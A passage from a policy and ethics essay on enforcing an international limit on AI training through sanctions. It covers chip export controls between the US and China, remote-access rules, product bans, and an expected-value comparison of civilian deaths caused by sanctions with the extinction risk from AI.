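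By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, would free a developer from liability for critical harms that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, so long as it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This rule may be fair for lawful models, but it would be a poor one for a prohibited training run, because a company could break the limit and still publish both documents.

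Anonymous contributors to open models are hard to sanction because a project's public record may show exactly what each account wrote but not who owns the account. Some contributors also don't deserve sanctions. Someone who fixed a bug three years before others pushed the model past the limit did nothing wrong and contributed almost nothing to the violation. The United States once tried to sanction open software instead of its authors. In August 2022 the Treasury listed Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments and that North Korean hackers had used. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury couldn't list code that nobody owned or controlled, and the Treasury withdrew the listing in March 2025. A sender would do better to look for the few people who supply the computing power, since they have to pay for it and can usually be identified.

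Scientists whose work was lawful when they did it are the simplest case in principle. Nobody should go to prison or lose their savings for training a model in 2026 that a treaty forbids in 2030. Yet *Article IX* would let inspectors interview these scientists and monitor their jobs and whereabouts, perhaps for the rest of their careers. These measures might be necessary, but they burden people who have done nothing wrong, and the countries that want them owe those people something in return.

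There is a good precedent for paying researchers. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments and Japan helped fund the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former weapons scientists grants for civilian research. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those who had received Western grants were less willing to. People may not tell an interviewer the truth, but the result is encouraging. Paying 20,000 AI researchers $300,000 each would cost $6 billion a year, less than the price of some data centres.

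### Evidence when the work is secret

Listing a person requires evidence that a prohibited project exists, that the person has a significant role in it, and that they know what it is. Satellite images and electricity records can help show that a large cluster exists, but they don't show who works there, and they may miss a small cluster. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

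Evidence about people has to come mostly from other people and from documents. Scher recommends protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and search warrants approved by an international judge. He models whistleblower rewards on an American programme for securities fraud, which pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards that large also attract liars and people with grudges, so a sender should have a second source before listing anyone on a whistleblower's word.

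Lie detectors can't reliably show that a particular researcher worked on a prohibited project. The American National Research Council found in 2003 that polygraphs were unreliable for screening employees, and even a better test would flag mostly innocent people when few researchers are guilty. Suppose that 50 out of 20,000 researchers work on a hidden project, and a test flags 80 percent of them and only 10 percent of everyone else. It will flag 40 guilty people and 1,995 innocent ones, so about one in fifty of those flagged will be guilty. Scher reasonably suggests using weak signals like this to prompt further investigation, but nobody should be sanctioned because of one alone.

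Knowledge is usually the hardest of the three to prove, but one of Scher's proposals would make it easier. High-risk organisations would regularly submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no forbidden research was under way. Anyone who knowingly signed a false statement would have created evidence against themselves. A private warning does much the same for ordinary staff, because those who stay after receiving it can't claim they didn't know. Executives are more likely to move their money if warned, so their assets should be frozen first and the reasons given within days.

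Governments will often say that their evidence is too secret to share. In 2010, the EU froze the assets of Fulmen, an Iranian electrical company, and its director, Fereydoun Mahmoudian, accusing them of working at Fordow, an enrichment site that Iran had built in secret. The EU's lawyers told the court that the evidence came from confidential sources and produced none of it, even for the judges alone. The EU's General Court annulled the listing in 2012, and the Court of Justice upheld that decision the following year. The accusation may have been true, but judges can examine secret evidence without giving it to the target. A government that won't show it even to them should find another source or leave the name off the sanctions list.

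## Cutting off chips, cloud computing and markets

A government that can't prove who works on a secret AI project can still refuse to supply what the project needs. A large project needs advanced chips, or rented time on someone else's, as well as electricity, money and, if it is a business, customers. The United States has tried to keep advanced chips from China since 2022, and the results are the best evidence of what a coalition could expect if it withheld chips to enforce an AI limit.

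### What a sender could withhold

| Input | How to withhold it | How soon the project would feel it | Who else uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Refuse export licences | Months, since installed chips go on working | Cloud companies, universities, carmakers, video services |
| Chipmaking equipment | Refuse machines, spare parts and repair visits | Months for parts, years for machines | Makers of chips for phones, cars and appliances |
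| Rented computing | Order data centres to close accounts | Minutes to days | Most businesses with software online |
| Power equipment | Refuse transformers and turbines | A year or more, and only at unfinished sites | Everyone on the electricity grid |
| Finance | Ban investment, freeze accounts | Weeks to months, or never if a state pays | Staff, suppliers, the owner's other businesses |
| Customers | Ban the developer's products | Months | Everyone who relies on the products |

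A ban on chip sales can't stop a training run that has already begun. But if the laboratory rents its computing, the cloud company could close its account and stop the run the same day without affecting other customers. This makes rented computing the fastest input to withhold and one of the easiest to withhold from a single target. Withholding it has no effect on a project that runs on its own chips in its own building.

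A few governments control the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. But withholding machines takes years to have much effect, and in 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC produced fairly advanced chips for a Huawei phone without extreme ultraviolet machines. A ban that also covered older machines would affect factories that make chips for cars and washing machines.

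Power equipment is a poor target for sanctions. Buyers of large transformers often wait two years or more, so a refusal to sell them could badly delay a new data centre. But hospitals and households depend on the same equipment, and a government that wanted the data centre enough could give it a transformer meant for a town, leaving the town short of power.

Investment is easier to withhold without hurting bystanders. Since January 2025, Americans may not invest in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. This rule is closer to a limit on AI than the chip controls are, because it depends on the size of the training run, but it applies only to Chinese developers. It harms ordinary people very little, but it may not hurt the developers much either, since they can turn to Chinese investors and government funds.

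### Four years of American chip controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell China the most capable AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with slower versions that stayed just under the limits. The government tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another slower chip, the H20.

The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August agreed to let Nvidia make them in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By then the Chinese government was less interested in the chip. Its regulators asked Nvidia whether the H20 contained a hidden way to track or disable it, and discouraged companies from buying it.

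In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump decided to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is several times as fast as the H20, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. The Commerce Department set the conditions a month later. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports could not reduce the supply to American buyers, China could receive at most half as many chips as American customers did, and a third party in the United States had to test the chips first.

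Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance. Beijing approved imports in March, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026), but later held up large shipments. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several of the biggest Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China, without explaining why. Nvidia had sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter.

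The latest change came on 16 November 2026, in a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. The rule restricts three ways for Chinese companies that can't buy advanced chips to use them anyway. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that these companies could rent the chips in a foreign data centre, have someone divert them through a third country, or design their own and pay a foreign factory to make them.

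Under the new part about renting, sellers need a licence if they know that a data centre outside the United States will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s. Data centres that already served such companies got 90 days to obtain a licence.

BIS also claims that providing much of this service has been illegal since 2023, but the service's customers had good reason to doubt this. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought its existing powers did not cover it. A company that followed BIS's published advice isn't culpable for breaking a rule that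 BIS announced later.

### Listing companies

The Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List. A company on it can't receive goods covered by American export rules without a licence, and officials usually refuse one. The department added the Chinese AI company SenseTime in 2019 for its part in the surveillance of Uyghurs. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, which develops language models, for helping China's military. Zhipu kept releasing models after the restrictions and went public in Hong Kong a year later.

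In November 2026 the department listed seven companies, including Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's chips. The legal grounds were a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule does not find that they had done so. According to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, Alibaba called the listing of its Singaporean subsidiary, one of the seven, a mistake. Megaspeed denied breaking American rules.

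A risk of diversion can be a fair reason to refuse to sell someone chips, because the buyer loses only that order. It is a weaker reason to require a licence for every item under the export rules, including ordinary equipment unrelated to AI, as the Commerce Department did. A company that BIS lists for risk alone also has no specific accusation to answer.

Experts disagree about whether the Megaspeed listing has any real effect. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks it barely affects the company's access to Nvidia's chips, because the department left out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that officials will now refuse Megaspeed licences by default. If that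 is right, the listing does have an effect, but mainly on a company that the new rules for Singapore would have covered anyway.

### Rivalry, and Beijing's view of it

These controls serve national rivalry and do not enforce any agreed limit on AI. American companies may train models as large as they like. A Chinese company could rent about 750 H100s abroad without crossing the new threshold. At their peak rate, these chips would reach 10^24 operations, the cap in the two draft agreements, in a little over two weeks. The same company would need a licence to rent a larger cluster, even for work that no AI limit would forbid, such as running a translation service.

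The American government had been willing to license the sale of the 600,000 H200 chips in Hong Kong, which could in principle do 10^24 operations in about half an hour. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump has also suggested letting China buy Blackwell chips, which are faster still, in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. That delay makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead, but very little sense if the aim is to prevent a dangerous training run, because a Blackwell chip will do as much arithmetic in 2029 as it does now.

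Chinese officials say much the same about the motive. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026) reports that after the November rule, the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and other countries. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", the latter meaning the application of US law to people outside US territory. Global Times is a state newspaper, so this is the government's position and not independent reporting.

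The complaint about discrimination is a good one, because the rule sorts customers by where their parent company has its headquarters, not by what they train. A careful Chinese company therefore faces a restriction that a reckless American one doesn't. The complaint about interference in normal trade is weaker, because Beijing itself held up the H200 shipments and has used its own export controls against American buyers.

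A coalition with a real AI limit could set itself apart by applying the same chip rules to its own companies. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or how they would apply.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Smugglers get AI chips into China despite the controls, but nobody knows how many. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling is extensive enough to make the controls useless.

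Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to deny that chips were being diverted. On 1 December 2026 he testified in private that some American chips had reached China, according to a congressman's account in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Two days later he publicly acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's restricted chips into China. Huang has an interest in playing the problem down, which makes his admission more credible.

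The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes further evidence, a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models suggesting they were trained on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. The study is good evidence of which chips the developers used, but not of how they got access to them. A Chinese company could have rented Blackwells in a Malaysian data centre, apparently lawfully at the time, and its model would show the same patterns.

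Renting chips remotely may well have mattered more than smuggling them, since customers had no need to smuggle chips they could use over the internet. After American rules tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced chips, though they are not obvious places for so much AI computing.

### Did the controls slow anyone down?

Some Chinese developers felt the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the November 2026 rule that it "sets everyone back in China". Liang and Lau might both gain from a looser policy, but their statements and DeepSeek's trouble with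 Huawei's chips make it likely that the controls slowed Chinese developers, though nobody has measured well by how much.

The shortage also pushed developers to get more out of the chips they had. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market, and its engineers wrote special software to get around the slow connections between them. If scarce chips lead developers to find better algorithms and publish them, as DeepSeek did, others can build a more capable model under an AI limit that counts operations. The effect is probably modest, because laboratories with plenty of chips look for better algorithms too.

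Critics of the controls worry most that China will build its own chips and stop needing foreign ones. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports Huang's argument that the restrictions could give Huawei a protected market. It also reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Neither man is neutral, because Huang sells chips and Amodei competes with Chinese laboratories.

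The weakness in Huang's argument is that Beijing turned away H200s it could have had. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that a Georgetown University researcher told TechCrunch that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping. A government that protects its own chipmakers even when American chips are for sale would probably have done so without the embargo.

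But American policy probably strengthened Beijing's resolve. Washington blocked, allowed and then taxed sales of the H20 chip within five months, and no buyer would want to depend on such an unpredictable supplier. A coalition that withholds chips to enforce an AI limit should keep its terms steady, so that a government can count on getting chips again once it complies.

### Costs to other countries

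In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups by how many advanced chips they could buy. Eighteen close allies could buy them almost freely, while China, Russia and about twenty others could buy almost none. Some 120 countries in between, including India, Switzerland and Poland, each faced a general cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, although most of the 120 had broken no rule about AI. Approved companies could exceed the cap.

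Industry and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. The rule's main effect on other countries was therefore uncertainty. The draft agreements on AI would treat non-signatory states similarly and would probably draw similar protests.

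The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which together have about 600 million people. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments, so Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The Commerce Department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Brazilian coffee growers, for example, could then lose sales because their government tolerated evasion of the chip rule.

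China's retaliation has reached further. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and military equipment. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In April 2025 Beijing answered Trump's tariffs with export controls on seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, and it broadened those controls that October.

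The rare earth controls applied to buyers everywhere. Within weeks, Ford closed a plant in Chicago for several days and Suzuki stopped making one of its cars in Japan because they couldn't get parts. Neither company had anything to do with the dispute. One of the seven metals, gadolinium, goes into the dye that patients receive before some MRI scans, though there is little evidence that any patient went without it.

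Trump and Xi reached a truce in October 2025, and China suspended the minerals ban and the October controls. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the minerals ban is now suspended until 27 January 2027, but that China still bans exports for American military use and keeps its general licensing requirements. Rare earth shipments are still far below their level before the 2025 escalation.

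China chose to stop these mineral exports, so it bears the main responsibility for the harm. But any government that now restricts China's access to chips can foresee retaliation, and proportionality covers foreseeable harm even when someone else causes it. Retaliation also makes a sender more likely to give up its sanctions. The mineral controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

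There is little evidence that the chip controls have hurt ordinary people in China. Nobody seems to have measured deaths, lost wages or delayed treatment caused by them, and the studies linking sanctions to higher death rates mostly concern trade and financial sanctions. Some harm is likely, since hospitals may pay more for computing and university groups may not get enough of it. The harm is probably small, because China is a large, fairly rich country whose hospitals can run Chinese open models on modest equipment. A poorer country with no chipmakers or AI developers of its own would have fewer alternatives.

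### Banning a developer's products

A ban on one company's products looks narrow because it names a single developer. Suppose that company runs a chatbot with more than a billion weekly users, roughly the size of ChatGPT, and trains a model above the limit. Several governments list the company and forbid their citizens and firms to deal with it. The effects would spread in stages:

1. App stores remove the chatbot, and banks refuse subscription payments.
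2. Other companies that built products on its models, such as a tutoring program or a clinic's note-taking software, have to replace them or shut them down.
3. Cloud companies that resell the models close accounts, probably including some that the governments meant to exempt.
4. Users move to rival chatbots, which may not have enough chips to serve them all.

Most users would only be annoyed. But if one in a hundred relied on the service for something they couldn't quickly replace, the ban would seriously inconvenience ten million people to reach a company with perhaps several thousand staff. Exemptions for essential services would reduce the number of users seriously affected.

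The ban might not slow the project. Most people use such chatbots for free, and serving them takes up chips that the company could use for training, so cutting them off would give the project more computing power. Losing paying customers would hurt the company, since 50 million people paying $20 a month bring in $12 billion a year, but it might have enough cash to finish the training run.

Governments have banned popular software before. In June 2024 the United States banned Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its products there, but let it keep updating existing customers' software for about 100 days. That gave customers time to switch to one of the many other antivirus programs. TikTok was harder to ban. An American law required its Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market from January 2025, but the app had about 170 million American users and Trump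 put off enforcement for a year. An AI developer may not believe a threat to ban a chatbot that a billion people use.

It would be better to ban only the model that broke the limit. If the ban came before the model's release, nobody outside the company would depend on it yet, and customers could keep using the company's older models. Inspectors would have to check that the company wasn't serving the new model under an old name. Such a ban would remove the commercial reason for a forbidden run, but it would do little to deter a developer that wants the model for its own research, or a state project with no customers.

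### When denial turns into pressure

A product ban usually works by putting financial pressure on the company, and much of the harm falls on users. Withholding chips from a single laboratory, as in the earlier example of the order for a thousand H100s, satisfies the principle of discrimination much better.

Advanced chips are general-purpose. The same H100 can train a forbidden model, recommend videos or help design a drug, and a seller can't tell from the order how it will be used. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that the November rule exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social networks. But a data centre that runs those systems during the day could train a forbidden model at night. Sanctioning governments that can't verify how chips are used will be tempted to refuse everyone in the target country, which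 puts the burden mostly on people who aren't liable for anything.

It is better to restrict chip purchases by size than by the buyer's nationality. Hospitals need far fewer chips than developers of leading models do, so restricting only large purchases spares most civilians. A lower threshold catches more hidden projects but also more universities and small firms. Any threshold fails if a project can split its orders among many front companies, so sellers would have to check who owns their customers and where the chips end up. Nvidia is developing software to help detect diverted chips, which could make these checks easier.

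A sender can also move from denial to pressure. Suppose a coalition refuses chips to a whole country because it can't find a hidden laboratory there. The country's hospitals and businesses then ask to rent computing power in a foreign data centre that inspectors can monitor, where nobody could train a forbidden model. If the coalition agrees, it is still trying to deny chips to the laboratory. If it refuses because it wants businesses to keep complaining to their government, it is using their losses as pressure and has to justify those losses as intended harm.

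The United States and China already use export controls to bargain. Washington allowed H200 sales after a summit, and Beijing has tied its suspension of the minerals ban to a trade truce that also covers tariffs. Governments may reasonably bargain over trade that way. But if a coalition would relax a ban on chips for a forbidden AI project in exchange for soybean purchases, its targets would be right to doubt that the project was ever the reason for the ban.

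## Weighing civilian harm against the danger from AI

An assessment of civilian harm gives an expected number of deaths, and a government then has to decide whether the sanction's purpose justifies them. If the purpose is to prevent human extinction, a simple comparison of expected deaths will justify almost any sanction.

### The calculation

One way to weigh a sanction is to multiply the number of lives at stake by how much the sanction lowers the probability of catastrophe, then compare the result with the civilian deaths it is expected to cause. The world has about 8 billion people, so lowering the probability that all of them die by 0.01 percentage points counts as saving 800,000 lives. That is well above every estimate of child deaths under the embargo on Iraq except Dyson's, which he later abandoned. By this reasoning, a government that thought an embargo would lower the risk by that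 much would be justified in repeating the one on Iraq.

A cut of one in a million would still count as 8,000 lives. Some people also count future generations. At today's birth rate, about 130 billion people would be born in the next thousand years, and including them raises the 800,000 to nearly 14 million.

Sanctions can have a large expected benefit even on a sceptical estimate of the danger from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) put it at about 0.4 percent. Even at the lower figure, a sanction that removed one-fortieth of the danger would save 800,000 lives in expectation, assuming a population of 8 billion.

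Nobody can measure a change of one in ten thousand in the probability of extinction. An official could just as confidently estimate one in a hundred thousand, which would reduce the expected number of lives saved from 800,000 to 80,000. The embargo might also increase the danger by frightening a government into hurrying its AI development. If it raised the probability of extinction by one in ten thousand, the same calculation would give 800,000 expected deaths in addition to those caused by the shortages.

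### Four limits

One answer is to forbid certain harms even when the expected benefits outweigh them. Christiansen and Powers, for example, rule out sanctions that endanger the survival of innocent people. Such a rule is simple, and a frightened government can't easily justify an exception to it.

But suppose an embargo would certainly stop a project that would otherwise certainly kill everyone. The people under the embargo would die with everyone else if the project went ahead, so keeping to the floor wouldn't save them. Most philosophers who believe in such rights accept that a large enough disaster overrides them, and it is hard to think of a larger one. I don't think defenders of the floor have a good answer to this, and I think they should concede the exception.

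The exception is compelling because the example makes both the danger and the remedy certain. But if a government expects an embargo to cut the risk by one in ten thousand, then in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the embargo harms people without affecting whether humanity survives. Some people would still choose the embargo, but they can't justify that choice by pointing to an example in which everyone is otherwise sure to die.

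A second answer is to compare the sanction with the least harmful measure that would work. In *The Last of Last Resort*, a paper for the Hague Institute for Global Justice, Aloyo (2014) proposes a version of this test, in which a policy is permissible only if it has a reasonable chance of achieving a just cause and severely harms the fewest innocent people. Harm to someone partly responsible counts for less, in proportion to their liability. If freezing a firm's accounts would stop a project as reliably as an embargo, the 8 billion lives at risk are an equally strong reason for either measure, so they can't justify choosing the embargo.

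Measures are rarely equally reliable, though. If the freeze had a 51 percent chance of success and the embargo a 95 percent chance, it would be strange to ignore the difference just because 51 percent was already a reasonable chance.

The sender should count only the extra reduction in risk that each harsher measure brings. An embargo on everything includes an embargo on chips. If withholding chips accounts for most of the reduction in risk, banning fertiliser and medicine adds little. Counting this way then removes most of the apparent benefit of broad sanctions, but not all of it, because even a small extra reduction in risk, multiplied by 8 billion people, amounts to a great many lives saved in expectation.

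The last answer is to disregard very small or disputed probabilities. A fixed cut-off would be arbitrary, and it would let a government ignore a real opportunity to reduce the risk by dividing it into small measures. A thousand independent measures that each cut the risk by about one in a million would together cut it by about one in a thousand. Airlines rightly spend money on failures that happen once in a million flights, because engineers have good evidence about how often parts fail. Nobody has comparable evidence about how an embargo changes the danger from a particular training run.

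The strength of evidence needed for a measure should depend on whom it hurts. A government can refuse to sell chips on a plausible suspicion, because a mistake would do little harm. Before it does something that will probably kill thousands of people, it should have a case that holds up across the range of estimates that informed people defend, including people who don't work for that government. This standard might delay a necessary measure if experts remain divided until late, which is a good reason to have effective measures available that kill almost nobody.

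### How often sanctions succeed

The calculation also needs a chance of success, and two well-known studies disagree about it.

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues divided 174 sanctions cases between 1914 and 2000 into 204 episodes. They scored each episode from one to four on how far the sender got what it wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted nine or more as a success, so a partly achieved goal could qualify. By this standard, 34 percent of episodes succeeded.

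| What the sender wanted | Episodes | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| A modest change of policy | 43 | 51% |
| A change of regime, or democracy | 80 | 31% |
| An end to a minor military adventure | 19 | 21% |
| A weaker military in the target country | 29 | 31% |
| Another major change of policy | 33 | 30% |

Making a government give up an AI project it considers vital most resembles the goals in the last two rows of the table. Seven of the nine successful attempts to weaken a military also involved other measures, such as military force or covert action. Sanctions succeeded only 19 percent of the time when the sender and target already had hostile relations. Hufbauer and colleagues also found that autocracies gave in 28 percent of the time and democracies 47 percent.

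Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the 40 successes that an earlier edition had claimed among 115 cases. He concluded that force had settled 18, that there was no evidence the target had made the concession in eight, that six were trade disputes, and that three were impossible to judge. Three of the remaining five concerned minor matters, such as Canada's decision not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem.

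The most relevant of the five cases is South Korea's cancellation of a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant that the United States and Canada opposed in the 1970s. Reprocessing separates plutonium that a country can use in bombs. But South Korea was an ally that relied on American troops, and Pape credits the sanctions mainly because he lacked firm evidence for another explanation. The case is an encouraging precedent for stopping a dangerous project in a friendly country, but a poor guide to how a hostile country would respond.

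Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions helped, while Pape asks whether they worked without force. A coalition that hopes to avoid bombing a data centre should care more about Pape's question. However, he counts only attempts to coerce a government by damaging its whole economy, and deliberately leaves out embargoes that deny a rival specific goods. His low success rate is therefore strong evidence against relying on economy-wide pressure, but almost no evidence about withholding chips.

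They also disagree about whether sanctions that do more economic damage succeed more often. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, successful sanctions cost the target 3.3 percent of its national income on average, and failed ones 1.6 percent. Pape found no significant relationship. Biafra, Iran in the 1950s and Rhodesia each lost 13 to 15 percent and held out. Iraq lost 48 percent and still hadn't given in when he wrote. Hufbauer and colleagues leave Iraq out of their averages as an extreme outlier, which is reasonable when calculating an average, but a government planning a severe embargo should consider the extreme cases.

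Newer figures don't settle the dispute. According to The New York Times (2022), researchers who built the Global Sanctions Database judged that sanctions had at least partly achieved about half of their stated goals and completely achieved about 35 percent, though two of them warned that these judgments were partly subjective. In a 2014 essay for Cato Unbound, Hufbauer counted 15 successes in 53 attempts at major goals since 1970, which is 28 percent, not the 22 percent he gives. Sanctions that the United States imposed alone succeeded in 10 of 19 episodes before 1970 but only 11 of 54 afterwards.

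There is also little recent evidence about full embargoes. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, report that complete trade bans affected 3 percent of country pairs in the early 1990s and have affected less than a tenth of a percent since 2003. For an embargo on a hostile government, any estimated success rate from about 4 percent, which is Pape's figure, to about 30 percent is defensible.

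### One country, four measures

Suppose a country of 50 million people shelters a firm that is training a model far above an AI limit. A coalition is considering sanctions on named individuals, a refusal to supply chips, sanctions on the country's banks, and an embargo. The numbers below are all assumed, and are meant to show which ones matter.

- The country has 400,000 deaths in an ordinary year.
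- Left alone, the project finishes in two years and then has a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth.
- A measure that stops the project in time removes this danger.
- A measure that backfires doubles it, because the government gives the project more money, skips safety checks, or hides it from inspectors.
- The sanctions last two years.
- Listings kill nobody, and the chip refusal kills 200 people a year by delaying purchases for hospitals and laboratories.
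- Banking sanctions kill 15,000 a year. This is roughly what the averages in *Effects of international sanctions on age specific mortality*, the study by Rodríguez and colleagues, imply for a country of this size.
- An embargo kills 40,000 a year.

A one in 1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people equals 8 million expected deaths. A measure therefore saves an expected 80,000 lives for each percentage point by which it is more likely to stop the project than to backfire. In the table, each measure includes those above it.

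| Measure | Assumed chance of stopping the project | Assumed chance of backfiring | Lives counted as saved | Assumed civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal listings | 3% | 1% | 160,000 | 0 |
| Chip refusal | 22% | 5% | 1,360,000 | 400 |
| Banking sanctions | 26% | 8% | 1,440,000 | 30,400 |
| Embargo | 29% | 12% | 1,360,000 | 80,000 |

A full embargo is better than doing nothing, since it saves 1,360,000 lives and causes 80,000 deaths, but it is worse than stopping at banking sanctions. Adding the chip refusal to the listings saves 1.2 million lives and causes 400 deaths. Adding banking sanctions saves another 80,000 lives and causes 30,000 deaths, which still looks worthwhile. Going on to a full embargo kills about 50,000 more people and makes the world slightly less safe, because under these assumptions it adds more to the chance of backfiring than to the chance of success.

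A small change in the estimated risk would reverse that verdict on the embargo. If the embargo's chance of backfiring were 9 percent instead of 12, it would save 160,000 more lives than the banking sanctions. The case for the banking sanctions is no more robust. If their chance of backfiring were 9 percent instead of 8, they would kill 30,000 people for no benefit. No intelligence service can distinguish an 8 percent chance from a 9 percent chance, so a decision about tens of thousands of deaths would rest on a guess.

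The chip refusal remains worthwhile even if the project's chance of killing everyone is only one in 3 million, while banking sanctions stop being worthwhile below about one in 2,700.

However, the chip refusal can do more harm than good if it comes too late. For example, if the project already has nearly all its chips, the refusal might add only two percentage points to the chance of success but four to the chance of backfiring.

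The project also threatens people who live in the sanctioned country. Under the first set of assumptions, the chip refusal cuts a resident's risk of dying in a catastrophe by one in 6,700 and adds a one in 125,000 risk of dying from the refusal, so residents should want it. Banking sanctions cut a resident's risk of dying in a catastrophe by one in 100,000 and add a one in 1,700 risk of dying from the sanctions. Nearly all the benefit goes to people in other countries, and for residents the added risk is about 60 times the risk removed.

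This helps specify when a real extinction risk may override the usual limits. The override is easiest to defend when a sanction makes even the people it hurts safer on balance. For the banking sanctions to do that, the project would need about a 6 percent chance of killing everyone. Someone could object that 50 million people shouldn't have a veto over measures that protect 8 billion, and I think that is right if the benefit to everyone else is large and well established. Here the benefit is 80,000 expected lives, based on an estimate of one percentage point that nobody can check.

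### Waiting for pressure to work

The project in the example finishes in two years. Among the episodes that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average, and those that succeeded in weakening a military lasted 6.2 years. Pape found only eight cases that he counted as successes or couldn't rule out, and in those the target gave in after an average of 14 months.

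Even good forecasters can misjudge how long sanctions will last. In December 1990, Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably make Iraq leave Kuwait, but only after one to two years. The coalition went to war the next month, so their forecast about Kuwait was never tested, but the embargo lasted almost 13 years.

The slowness of sanctions is a bigger problem for AI than for most other uses, because the prohibited project becomes easier as time passes. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold each year, a job that takes 10^24 operations today will take about 8 × 10^21 after 4.4 years, the average time a successful sanction takes to work. That is below the 10^22 operations at which monitoring of training would begin under the draft agreements, so the developer could then do the same job on a cluster that nobody was inspecting. The treaty's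 limits on research might slow this trend, but a country sheltering a prohibited project is unlikely to observe them.

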